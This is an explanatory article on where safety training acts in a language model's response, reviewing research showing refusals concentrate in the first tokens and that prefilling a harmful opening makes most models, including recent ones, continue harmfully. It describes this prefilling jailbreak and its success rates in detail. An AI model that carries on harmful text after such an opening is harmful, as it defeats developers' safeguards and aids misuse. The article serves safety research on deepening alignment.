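# Where in a Generated Response Safety Training Resides

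## What does it mean to ask where safety training resides?

Safety training, a late stage in a chatbot's development, teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. This produces a *base model*, which will usually answer a harmful request as readily as any other. Further training turns it into an *aligned model*, the kind that people chat with.

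A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so safety training could change its behaviour at every token or at only a few. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that in current models it mostly changes the first few, which the paper calls *shallow safety alignment*. Whether this is right depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "where" means, because researchers use the word for at least three different measurements.

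### How a chat model writes a response

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Models that work this way are called *left-to-right*, or autoregressive. The *depth* of a position is the number of response tokens before it, so the first token of a response has depth zero.

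The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these per-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times \pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\times\cdots$$

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so one tiny factor makes the whole product tiny. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which training drives the first factor of a harmful response to zero but leaves the product of the later factors at one. The whole response then has probability zero, and the model looks perfectly safe. But if the first token gets written anyway, the model will write the rest with probability one.

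A *chat template* converts a conversation into a single sequence of tokens for the model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, stresses that chat models, like base models, only continue a sequence. The template adds control tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. The format is a convention, and the guide shows two chat models that share a base model but use different control tokens. The control tokens between the user's message and the model's response form the *assistant header*. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

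Developers usually turn the base model into the aligned one with a mixture of methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example requests paired with good responses, raising the probability of each token in those responses. For a harmful request, the good response is a refusal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model writes its own responses and people compare them in pairs. A second model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference.

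The resulting refusals are very uniform. Qi and colleagues gave two small chat models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The openings are regular enough that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates how likely a model is to refuse without generating a response, using only the probability the model gives to typical refusal tokens at the first position. For Gemma 2B IT, the typical token is "I".

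### Three senses of "reside"

Safety training might reside wherever it changed the next-token distribution. To find out, researchers take a harmful request with a harmful response, walk along the response, and at every position compare what the aligned model and the base model would have written next. The usual measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

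Here $P$ is the aligned model's distribution, $Q$ is the base model's, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $P$ puts weight on tokens that are unlikely under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "refuse" and "comply". At the first position of the response, the base model gives them 0.05 and 0.95, and the aligned model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is

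$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.05} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.95} \approx 2.92 - 0.08 = 2.84 \text{ nats.}$$

Some way into the harmful response, the base model gives "refuse" 0.02 and the aligned model gives it 0.03:

$$0.03\,\ln\frac{0.03}{0.02} + 0.97\,\ln\frac{0.97}{0.98} \approx 0.0122 - 0.0099 \approx 0.002 \text{ nats.}$$

The first number is more than a thousand times the second. (The order of the two models matters. With base and aligned swapped, the first position gives about 3.52.) In practice researchers average over many responses. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method for reasoning models, writes the average at position $k$ as

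$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $D_k$ is the set of examples that have a token at position $k$ and $y_{<k}$ is the response up to that point. Plotted against $k$, this shows where training made its changes.

The divergence between a base model and its aligned version doesn't show what training changed. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined the tokens that a base model still rates higher than its aligned version does. Many were harmless, and the paper concludes that safety training shifts style and structure across the whole vocabulary. A high divergence could therefore come partly from a change in tone.

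The two models can also behave quite differently over a stretch where the curve is low and flat. In the toy example, a refusal probability of 3% in the aligned model instead of the base model's 2% barely raises the curve. But if that difference held at each of 100 successive positions, the aligned model would get through all of them without refusing about 5% of the time, and the base model about 13%.

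A more direct approach is to change some tokens and see whether the outcome changes. *Prefilling* means fixing the first $k$ tokens of the response and letting the model write the rest. Researchers can prefill the opening of a harmful response and measure how often the model still returns to a refusal as $k$ increases. They can also prefill the opening of a refusal and see whether a base model continues safely. Unlike a divergence curve, prefilling is an intervention, so if changing the first few tokens changes the outcome, the outcome depended on those tokens.

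Prefilling is also an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, forcing a data format such as JSON and keeping a role-play character consistent. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), by the software company Agno. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, according to Hugging Face's guide, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block, while prefilling the reasoning leaves it open, so the two test different things.

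The remaining sense concerns what happens inside the network. At every token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states* or activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a property from them, such as whether the text is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, finds that models represent harmfulness separately from whether they are about to refuse. Hidden states cluster by whether the instruction is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model will refuse at the last token of the full prompt, which ends with the template's control tokens. A harmful request that the model accepts therefore clusters with harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

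The three measurements can give different results for the same model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefilling just 25 tokens of a harmful response cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The prefilling measurement therefore places safety in these models at the very start of the response. Yet a probe on the hidden states of an assistant header inserted partway through a response distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. So the information was present deep in responses that the models would otherwise have continued. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations indicate that content is harmful while a model is generating it, even when they had not indicated that the request was harmful.

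A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it or that safety training put it there. A base model may well have learned what harmful text looks like during pretraining. The result also depends on the position probed, and Zhang and colleagues got consistently worse results from the last token the model had written than from the inserted header.

In a reasoning model, "the first token" can mean the first token of the reasoning or the first token of the answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the first reasoning token in four open-weight models. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the token's text predicted almost nothing. Something close to a decision was therefore readable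 before any visible reasoning. The probes detect a coming refusal, which, on Zhao and colleagues' evidence, is not the same as a judgement of harm.

### Counting failures

The standard measure in prefilling experiments is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an evaluator judges the model's output harmful under a given test condition. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as the evaluator. They call this ratio the ASR only when the model is under attack, and the harmfulness rate otherwise.

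An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the evaluator. The simplest kind searches the output for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, objects that this measures format rather than harm. The method counts a harmless answer as harmful if it contains no refusal, and it can count a harmful answer as safe because it opens with a disclaimer. This is a problem for research on the openings of responses, because the evaluator's verdict depends on the same feature whose importance is in dispute.

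Most current work therefore uses a trained classifier or another language model as the judge, and these judges disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators over identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. A human annotator, one of the researchers, put it at 5.0%. The scoring threshold also matters. Across the responses of both models in the study, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. The evaluators agreed much more on large differences, and all eight scored one of the study's two attacks at least 58 points above the other. A three-point gap between two models therefore means little unless the evaluator has been checked against human labels, though disagreement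 between evaluators is unlikely to explain a gap of fifty points.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of automated judges. It compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found their accuracy not much better than chance. But the labels covered only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals, so the finding applies to contested cases. This is consistent with Wan and colleagues' result, where all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses and disagreed only on the other 112.

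Responses that agree to help but then stop without providing any content are a contested case that matters especially for prefilling. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested language-model judges on such responses. One judge was explicitly instructed to treat them as harmless but still gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1. A prefilled response begins with this sort of agreement, so a judge that reads the whole text may be scoring words the experimenter wrote. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by searching only the next 50 tokens for a refusal, but their method counts a model that drifts into harmless text as failing to refuse. Subtracting their refusal rates from 100% therefore does not give success rates comparable to Qi and colleagues'.

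### When text does not run from left to right

Everything so far assumes that one model writes the response from the first token to the last. Three kinds of system test the claim about first tokens. Code models that fill a gap between existing passages may have no natural place to begin a refusal, because the text around the gap is already fixed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them, so the opening words may come from a model with different safety training. Diffusion language models fill in a masked response over several steps and in no fixed order, so the first word of the response may not be the first one the model settles on.

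## What shows that refusal is concentrated in the first tokens?

A model's safety alignment is shallow if the model behaves safely over the first few tokens of its response and its next-token distribution at later positions stays close to the base model's. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) states these as separate conditions, and a model could meet one without the other. For example, a model that refuses at the start but would also break off a harmful response a hundred tokens in meets only the first condition. Observing that chatbots refuse in their first sentence is therefore not enough to show that their alignment is shallow. Researchers also have to find out what a model writes after an opening that it would almost never produce by itself.

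Qi and colleagues gathered the original evidence in 2024, using the base and aligned versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They chose models whose safety training they considered the closest available to that of leading commercial models. They began the base models' responses with a refusal, began the aligned models' responses with a harmful answer, and compared the two versions' predictions token by token on the same harmful text.

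### A refusal opening makes a base model look safe

With no prefilled text, base Llama-2 gave harmful output 68.6% of the time and base Gemma 85.4% across the 330 harmful instructions of the HEx-PHI benchmark. The aligned versions did so 0% and 2.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then prefilled the base models' responses with a few words of refusal and let the models write the rest, without changing the models themselves. The table gives the share of harmful outputs for each opening.

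| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the best opening, base Gemma produced less harmful output than aligned Gemma did without a supplied opening. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked much better than "I apologize", perhaps because a sentence that starts with only "I apologize" can more easily go on to help.

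Qi and colleagues explain that text that starts with a refusal normally continues as one, and that a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by raising the probability of a few stock opening phrases and leaving the rest of the response to patterns the model had already learned. The aligned models open with such phrases on more than 96% of these requests, so the shortcut would cover nearly all of them.

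This experiment shows that the shortcut would be enough, but not that the model learned it in training, because a model with much deeper safety training would also open with "I cannot".

The low percentages may also not reflect refusals alone. The judge, GPT-4, scored each output from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so an output could avoid a 5 by being vague or incoherent as well as by being a proper refusal. Base models are prone to incoherence. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which proposes steering one model with another's predictions as it writes, scored base Llama-3.1-8B both with a judge and by searching for refusal phrases. The judge's safety score was as much as 34 percentage points higher because the judge correctly counted incoherent or repetitive text as harmless. Incoherence could explain some of the drop in the table, but it can't explain most of it, since the same base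 models were coherent enough to score a 5 on most requests when they had no opening to continue.

### After the opening, the two models mostly agree

Aligned models rarely write harmful responses, so Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the 330 instructions. They then computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of its answers.

In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues describe the total change from safety training as a budget, most of which went to the opening tokens.

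The curve's flat, low tail reflects something about how developers usually train these models, and not only the predictability of fluent text. Most words in fluent text are fairly predictable from the words before them. After "the capital of France is", a base model and its aligned version will both write "Paris", whatever safety training did. But if predictability were the whole explanation, the curve would fall for every pair of models, and there are pairs for which it stays high. Qi and colleagues raised the later part of the curve on the same harmful responses by training Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings. *SAVeR²* likewise reports that after training to reason about safety, a model's divergence stays high along the response on safety data and is very low on general data.

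It is harder to tell how much of the early peak has to do with safety, because chat training also changes how a model opens an ordinary answer. Two earlier studies, neither about refusal, found much the same pattern there. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took answers written by aligned models and looked up how highly the base model ranked each token. They called a position "shifted" if the aligned model's choice fell outside the base model's top three. Few positions were shifted, and the differences faded as the answer went on. Xiao Zhang and Ji Wu, whose work Qi and colleagues discuss, found that fine-tuning changes a model's predictions about topic and style mainly at the beginning of a text.

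*Nudging* (2024) applied the same ranking method to Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and found that base and aligned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. This may help explain the early divergence, because the base model is uncertain at the start of a response, where many openings would make sense. Some early divergence is therefore likely after any chat training, and only divergence beyond that can count as evidence about safety.

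*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how comparing a safety-trained model with its base model can mislead. It trained a model to write an assessment of the request before a token that marks its decision, and compared the result with both an unaligned counterpart and the original base model. The divergence from the base model was sharp from the first token. But the unaligned counterpart also differed from the base model there, because the base model started answering at once and the other two did not. The divergence from the unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and then faded. The first-token difference from the base model was therefore largely a change of format, and the change that mattered for safety came later. Qi and colleagues used the base model as their reference, so their curve can't separate the two kinds of change.

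What low divergence at later tokens means also depends on the text used. Lin and colleagues used the aligned model's own answers. If they had used its refusals, agreement at later tokens would have been unsurprising, since both the aligned and base models will finish a refusal once it has started. On harmful text, agreement at later tokens means that neither model is inclined to stop, which the shallow-alignment claim requires. However, the harmful text came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and aligned Llama-2 would almost never have written the first sentence. Every later position therefore shows how Llama-2 behaves in a situation it rarely gets into. It might behave differently if it began producing harmful content on its own, perhaps after a hedged start.

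Averaging could also hide a higher chance of refusal between sentences, the natural place to break off. Sentences end at different positions in different responses, so if the aligned model became more likely to refuse only at those points, averaging 330 responses at each token position would blur the spikes into a slightly raised tail. For these reasons, the curve is better read as indicating where training acted than as measuring how the model will behave.

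### A harmful opening usually carries the aligned model with it

Qi and colleagues tested the behaviour directly by prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of the harmful responses and letting it continue. With no prefilled tokens, the attack success rate was close to zero.

| Harmful tokens already in the response | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
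| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Five tokens, only a few words, produced most of the effect. Going from 20 tokens to 40 made no clear difference, given that the rate at 20 tokens varied by about 2.5 points between runs. This is what one would expect if the first tokens determine whether the model refuses and later tokens rarely change that.

Yet the attack success rate levels off at about 57%. Base Llama-2 reached 68.6% on the same requests with no harmful opening, so the aligned model was still somewhat safer than the base model, even 40 tokens into a harmful answer. Some of the remaining 43% of cases may be late refusals. But only a score of 5 counted as a success, so the 43% also includes answers that the judge found fairly harmful and scored 4, and the attack success rate alone doesn't measure how often the model stopped.

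Bad openings can also occur by chance, because models choose each token partly at random. When Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat under varied sampling settings, the attack success rate on the same benchmark was 54.9%. They think some of the samples missed the usual refusal phrase and then continued without it. That fits the other results, although the success rate alone does not show how the successful responses began.

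### When models refuse, they do it at once

The KL curve and the prefilling tests of Qi and colleagues both rely on harmful text that another model wrote. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, looked at responses that the tested models wrote themselves. They gave 800 harmful queries, disguised or altered in six ways, to two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and noted where in each response a refusal phrase appeared.

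| Model | Refusal within the first five tokens | Refusal later | No refusal phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 478 | 2 | 320 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 441 | 2 | 357 |

When the models got past the fifth token without refusing, they rarely refused later. The 8B model did so in 2 of 322 such responses and the 70B model in 2 of 359, or about 0.6% for each.

These responses avoid the problem of foreign text, but the count could miss some late refusals. It includes only responses with refusal phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", so it would miss one that trailed off into harmless generalities or ended with a warning in other words. Some of the responses without a refusal may also have contained nothing harmful, so the model would have had no reason to stop. The count shows that late refusals are very rare, but not how many there should have been. Yuan and colleagues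 trace the pattern to the examples used in safety training, where the refusal nearly always comes first.

### Newer and larger models

Zhang and colleagues extended the prefilling test from Llama-2 and the first Gemma to a range of newer models, and from 40 tokens to as many as 2,500. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests from four benchmarks at length, producing responses that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then cut these responses off at different depths and gave them to the newer models to continue.

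Refusal rates fell below 10% at 25 tokens of harmful text for models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and continued towards zero as the text grew longer. At 500 tokens, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 1.3% of the time on HEx-PHI, 0.4% on another benchmark and never on the remaining two. One might have hoped that refusals would increase with length, since a harmful answer is far easier to recognize after 500 tokens than after five.

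Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, also showed this weakness. Zhang and colleagues class it as strongly and deeply aligned, yet its refusal rate was below 25% at a depth of 100 tokens. The rate fell to between 0% and 15% across the four benchmarks as the depth increased towards 2,500. This result helps show how widely the claim applies, because the original evidence came from seven-billion-parameter models that anyone could download.

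These figures look more extreme than the 57% that Qi and colleagues measured, but the two aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues counted only refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that refused after 60 would fail their test.

Phrase searches can also overstate safety. *ALIGNBEAM* found that for certain categories of request, such as fraud and privacy, some models refused in stock words and then complied. These errors make the exact height of each curve unreliable, but none of them is likely to account for a fall from nearly 100% to below 10%.

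Evaluations from 2026 suggest that the weakness has persisted. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found it in all 50 open-weight models they tested. However, some reasoning models held up better, and the highest attack success rates assume the attacker can make many attempts at each request.

Most of the evidence on closed models comes from their developers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more robust to misuse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better refusals at the start of a response automatically lead to better behaviour later.

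### Who can still write the opening?

Access to prefilling has narrowed since 2024, when Qi and colleagues cited Anthropic's interface as an example of a commercial product that offered it. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, still describes the feature, but only for some models. On others, a request that ends with a partly written response produces an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the company's newest models among those that reject prefilling, as their 5.1 predecessors did, and recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead.

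Rejecting such requests makes a harmful opening much harder to supply, but it doesn't change what the model would write after one. It also means that outside researchers can't simply rerun the Claude Sonnet 4 measurement on its successors, so it is harder for them to check whether those models have improved.

Developers of open-weight models can't restrict access through an interface. Whoever runs the model controls every token it reads, including those presented as its own response. Any user can therefore create the conditions that the refusal-by-depth curve describes, and the developer's only lasting protection is whatever training put into the weights.

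### Continuing is not the same as failing to notice

Prefilling tests, counts of late refusals and the KL curve measure only a model's output, so they don't show that an aligned model stops telling harmful text from harmless text once its response is under way. Zhang and colleagues used probes and found information about harm that the output did not reflect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) similarly found that when a model complies after a prefilled opening, it represents the request as harmful just as strongly as it does the requests it refuses.

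## Why does training change the opening and little else?

Safety training makes refusal depend almost entirely on how a response begins. Researchers have variously attributed this to what the training objective rewards, which texts training uses, and how training updates the model. These explanations overlap but imply different ways to make refusal persist beyond the opening.

### Changing the opening is enough

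A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can bring it to zero by suppressing the first token alone, as in the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe. To make a 100-token harmful response a million times less likely, training could cut the first token's probability by a factor of a million or cut every token's probability by about 13%. An objective that depends only on the whole response's probability treats the two as equal.

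In DPO, for example, the loss for each pair of responses depends only on a margin, which is how much training has raised the preferred response's log-probability minus how much it has raised the rejected one's. Every token's update carries the same weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. Once the margin times a constant in the loss reaches 4, the weight is about 0.02, whichever tokens produced the margin. So if the opening tokens produce all of it, the other tokens get only small updates from then on.

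This shows that a shallow solution satisfies the objective, but it doesn't explain why training finds it, since suppressing the fiftieth token would lower the total just as well. Training probably favors the opening because harmful answers to different requests begin in similar ways and then diverge, so one change to the opening covers many of them.

### Training rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer

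Qi and colleagues also point to the training data as a cause. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write a harmful paragraph and then refuse to continue it. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training has almost no chance to penalize it for continuing one harmfully.

A toy calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a model has two chances to refuse, one at the first token and one later, and its response is harmful only if it misses both. If the probabilities of refusing are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected harm is $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The model computes these probabilities from internal scores called *logits*. Training adjusts the model along the *gradient*, the rate at which expected harm changes as the logits change. The table gives the size of the gradient for each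 refusal logit when $p_2$ is 0.02.

| Probability of refusing at the first token | Gradient for the first chance | Gradient for the later chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (before training) | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| 0.98 (after the opening has improved) | 0.019 | 0.0004 |

At the start, the later chance to refuse gets 40% as much training pressure as the first. That pressure then falls by 98%, because only 2% of responses still get that far. In this example, reinforcement learning could have taught the model to refuse late, but it taught early refusal first, and that removed most of the opportunities to learn late refusal.

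Adding the missing data helps, as it should if its absence is the cause. Qi and colleagues used the ordinary training loss to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. When a response already began with 40 harmful tokens, this training reduced the attack success rate from 57.0% to 4.5%. Models can therefore learn to refuse at later positions. Qi and colleagues note that these examples aren't coherent natural language, which helps explain why neither human writers nor the model itself would produce them.

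### Confident predictions leave little to learn

Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because refusals can be long. Qi and colleagues quote one that is 325 tokens long, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tries to explain why training on the later tokens changes so little.

The paper's central idea is *autoregressive consistency*, the tendency of a model to carry on with whatever kind of text it has begun. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

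$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\quad\text{for every }t>t_c.$$

The paper assumes that the base model can already continue both refusals and harmful answers once they have begun. For example, if a response starts with "I cannot fulfill", the base model can already complete the refusal.

The usual loss for a token with probability $p$ is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$. Its gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.99, the gradients are $-0.95$ and $-0.01$, so the second is 95 times smaller in magnitude. Training therefore mainly corrects the base model's wrong predictions about whether to refuse, since the model already predicts well how a refusal continues.

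The proof uses the *softmax Jacobian*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and its Jacobian is the table of how fast each probability changes with each logit. The entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere, so they are all close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The paper shows that the sum of their squares is below $2\epsilon$ at every position after $t_c$.

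If the logits don't change too sharply with the model's weights, late tokens contribute little to each update, and updates driven by the opening tokens barely change the late predictions, even though the same weights produce both. After one update the late predictions are nearly as confident as before, so the same argument applies to the next update. Repeating it gives the paper's theorem that, after supervised fine-tuning or DPO, the model's late predictions remain within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

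The theorem holds only if the total change in the weights stays below a fixed limit, so the more updates there are, the smaller each must be. Real training may exceed that limit. The paper also assumes that the model learns to refuse at the start of a response, and proves only that the rest of the response changes little.

The assumption of near-certainty is a bigger problem. The paper measured the probabilities that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to successive tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probabilities rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5. The paper calls this a "soft" analogue of its assumption and argues that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible.

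That is a fair point about language, but the mathematical argument requires more. At a probability of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the bound on the Jacobian is 1. Every softmax Jacobian already has a sum of squares below 1, so the bound adds no information. The cross-entropy gradient at 0.5 is $-0.5$, about half the size of the opening token's in the example above. The theory may still work well for some tokens, because an average of 0.5 could combine many near-certain tokens with others that are hard for the model to predict.

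Small gradients can also add up. If 300 late tokens each have a probability of 0.99, they contribute 0.01 each, or 3 in total, compared with 0.95 for one opening token. But the late tokens differ from one refusal to the next, so their effects may partly cancel, while nearly every refusal begins with the same few words. This repetition, which the theorem doesn't account for, might matter as much as the base model's confidence.

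When Qi and colleagues trained aligned Llama-2 on harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens than later. This training removed safety instead of adding it, but it shows the same imbalance. The aligned model gave the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probability and later tokens much higher probability.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* also tested its theory on aligned models and found that harmful text appearing later in a response can make the rest harmful, even after a long refusal. The problem is therefore the model's general tendency to continue the preceding text, not only weak openings.

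### Does the training signal fade with distance?

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* attributes the pattern to token position. It argues that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, and that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parts of the computation that handle them receive gradients from many loss terms, while a late token contributes only to its own loss term. On this view, safety training starts to change the whole response but doesn't finish changing the later positions.

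In a transformer, the design behind current language models, information from any earlier token is directly available at a late one, and the number of layers doesn't grow with position. The dilution argument would better fit an older kind of network that passes information along one token at a time. Early tokens do influence later predictions, but this is true of all left-to-right training, including pretraining. If that influence prevented learning at late positions, base models should be bad at predicting the later parts of a text, and they aren't.

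The paper's evidence is also indirect. It counted how many of the models' most likely tokens were *base-favoured*, meaning that the base model rates them higher than the aligned model does. After harmful openings there were about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth onward, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The paper treats these tokens as signs of incomplete learning, yet there are more of them at the start, where safety training is supposed to have worked best. It attributes the early ones to competition between the two models' preferences. But probabilities sum to one, so wherever two models differ, each must favour some tokens. The paper also compared base Llama-3.1 with an aligned Llama-3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

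### No gradient once harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the score that reinforcement learning gives to a whole response. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes

$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

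to the gradient of expected harm, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The covariance measures whether the choice of the next token makes a difference to harm. If some tokens lead to a refusal and others to a harmful answer, training can move probability from one group to the other. If every token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and there is nothing to gain.

Young defines the *harm horizon* as the point after which harm no longer depends on the remaining tokens. The gradient is exactly zero beyond that point. Before it, the gradient is limited by *harm information*, Young's term for how much the next token changes the expected harm. When the pressure to reduce harm is weak, the divergence between the aligned and base models also follows harm information. If the opening determines whether a response is harmful, this produces the divergence's early peak and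 flat tail.

The effect in the toy calculation also appears in the formula. The outer average is over responses that the model writes, so a harmful beginning that it rarely produces gets little weight, even if the next token after it would matter a great deal.

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to standard objectives and not a failure of training. This is too strong unless a late refusal makes no difference to the harm score. The objective that Young analyses is $\lambda$ times the expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model, and its exact minimum has a known form:

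$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}.$$

Suppose that refusing partway through a response lowers its harm score from 1 to 0. The optimal model then multiplies the base model's odds of a late refusal by $e^\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$, a 2% chance becomes about 75%. The optimal change would therefore extend deep into the response, but training would miss it because responses sampled in training rarely reach the point where the change is needed. If the scorer instead assigns the maximum harm score once a response begins badly, regardless of what follows, the optimal change is shallow. Young acknowledges that a reward model, the learned scorer used in practice, may have its own harm horizon, a point after which the rest of the response doesn't affect the score.

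The paper is theoretical but makes a testable prediction. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, training the opening will also change later predictions somewhat. Young expects these late changes not to affect safety. Deep in a harmful answer, the aligned model would differ from the base model but be no more likely to stop. If so, higher KL divergence late in a response would not be evidence of deep alignment.

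*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* exaggerated the difference between the aligned and base models by lowering the scores of base-favoured tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its responses. After harmful openings of four tokens, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, which suggests that the difference at those positions is related to safety. However, four tokens is barely past the opening. The intervention also raised the divergence from 0.5–1.8 to 6–10, and only outputs with the maximum harm score counted as successes, so some of the improvement could come from degraded text.

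### How deep should refusal go?

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) develop a related theory of how deep safety alignment needs to be. They model a response as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. They assume that refusal is *absorbing*, meaning that a model that has refused never goes on to produce harmful text. Fine-tuning adds a bias towards staying in the refusal state, and they calculate how many training steps bring the chance of leaving it below a chosen threshold.

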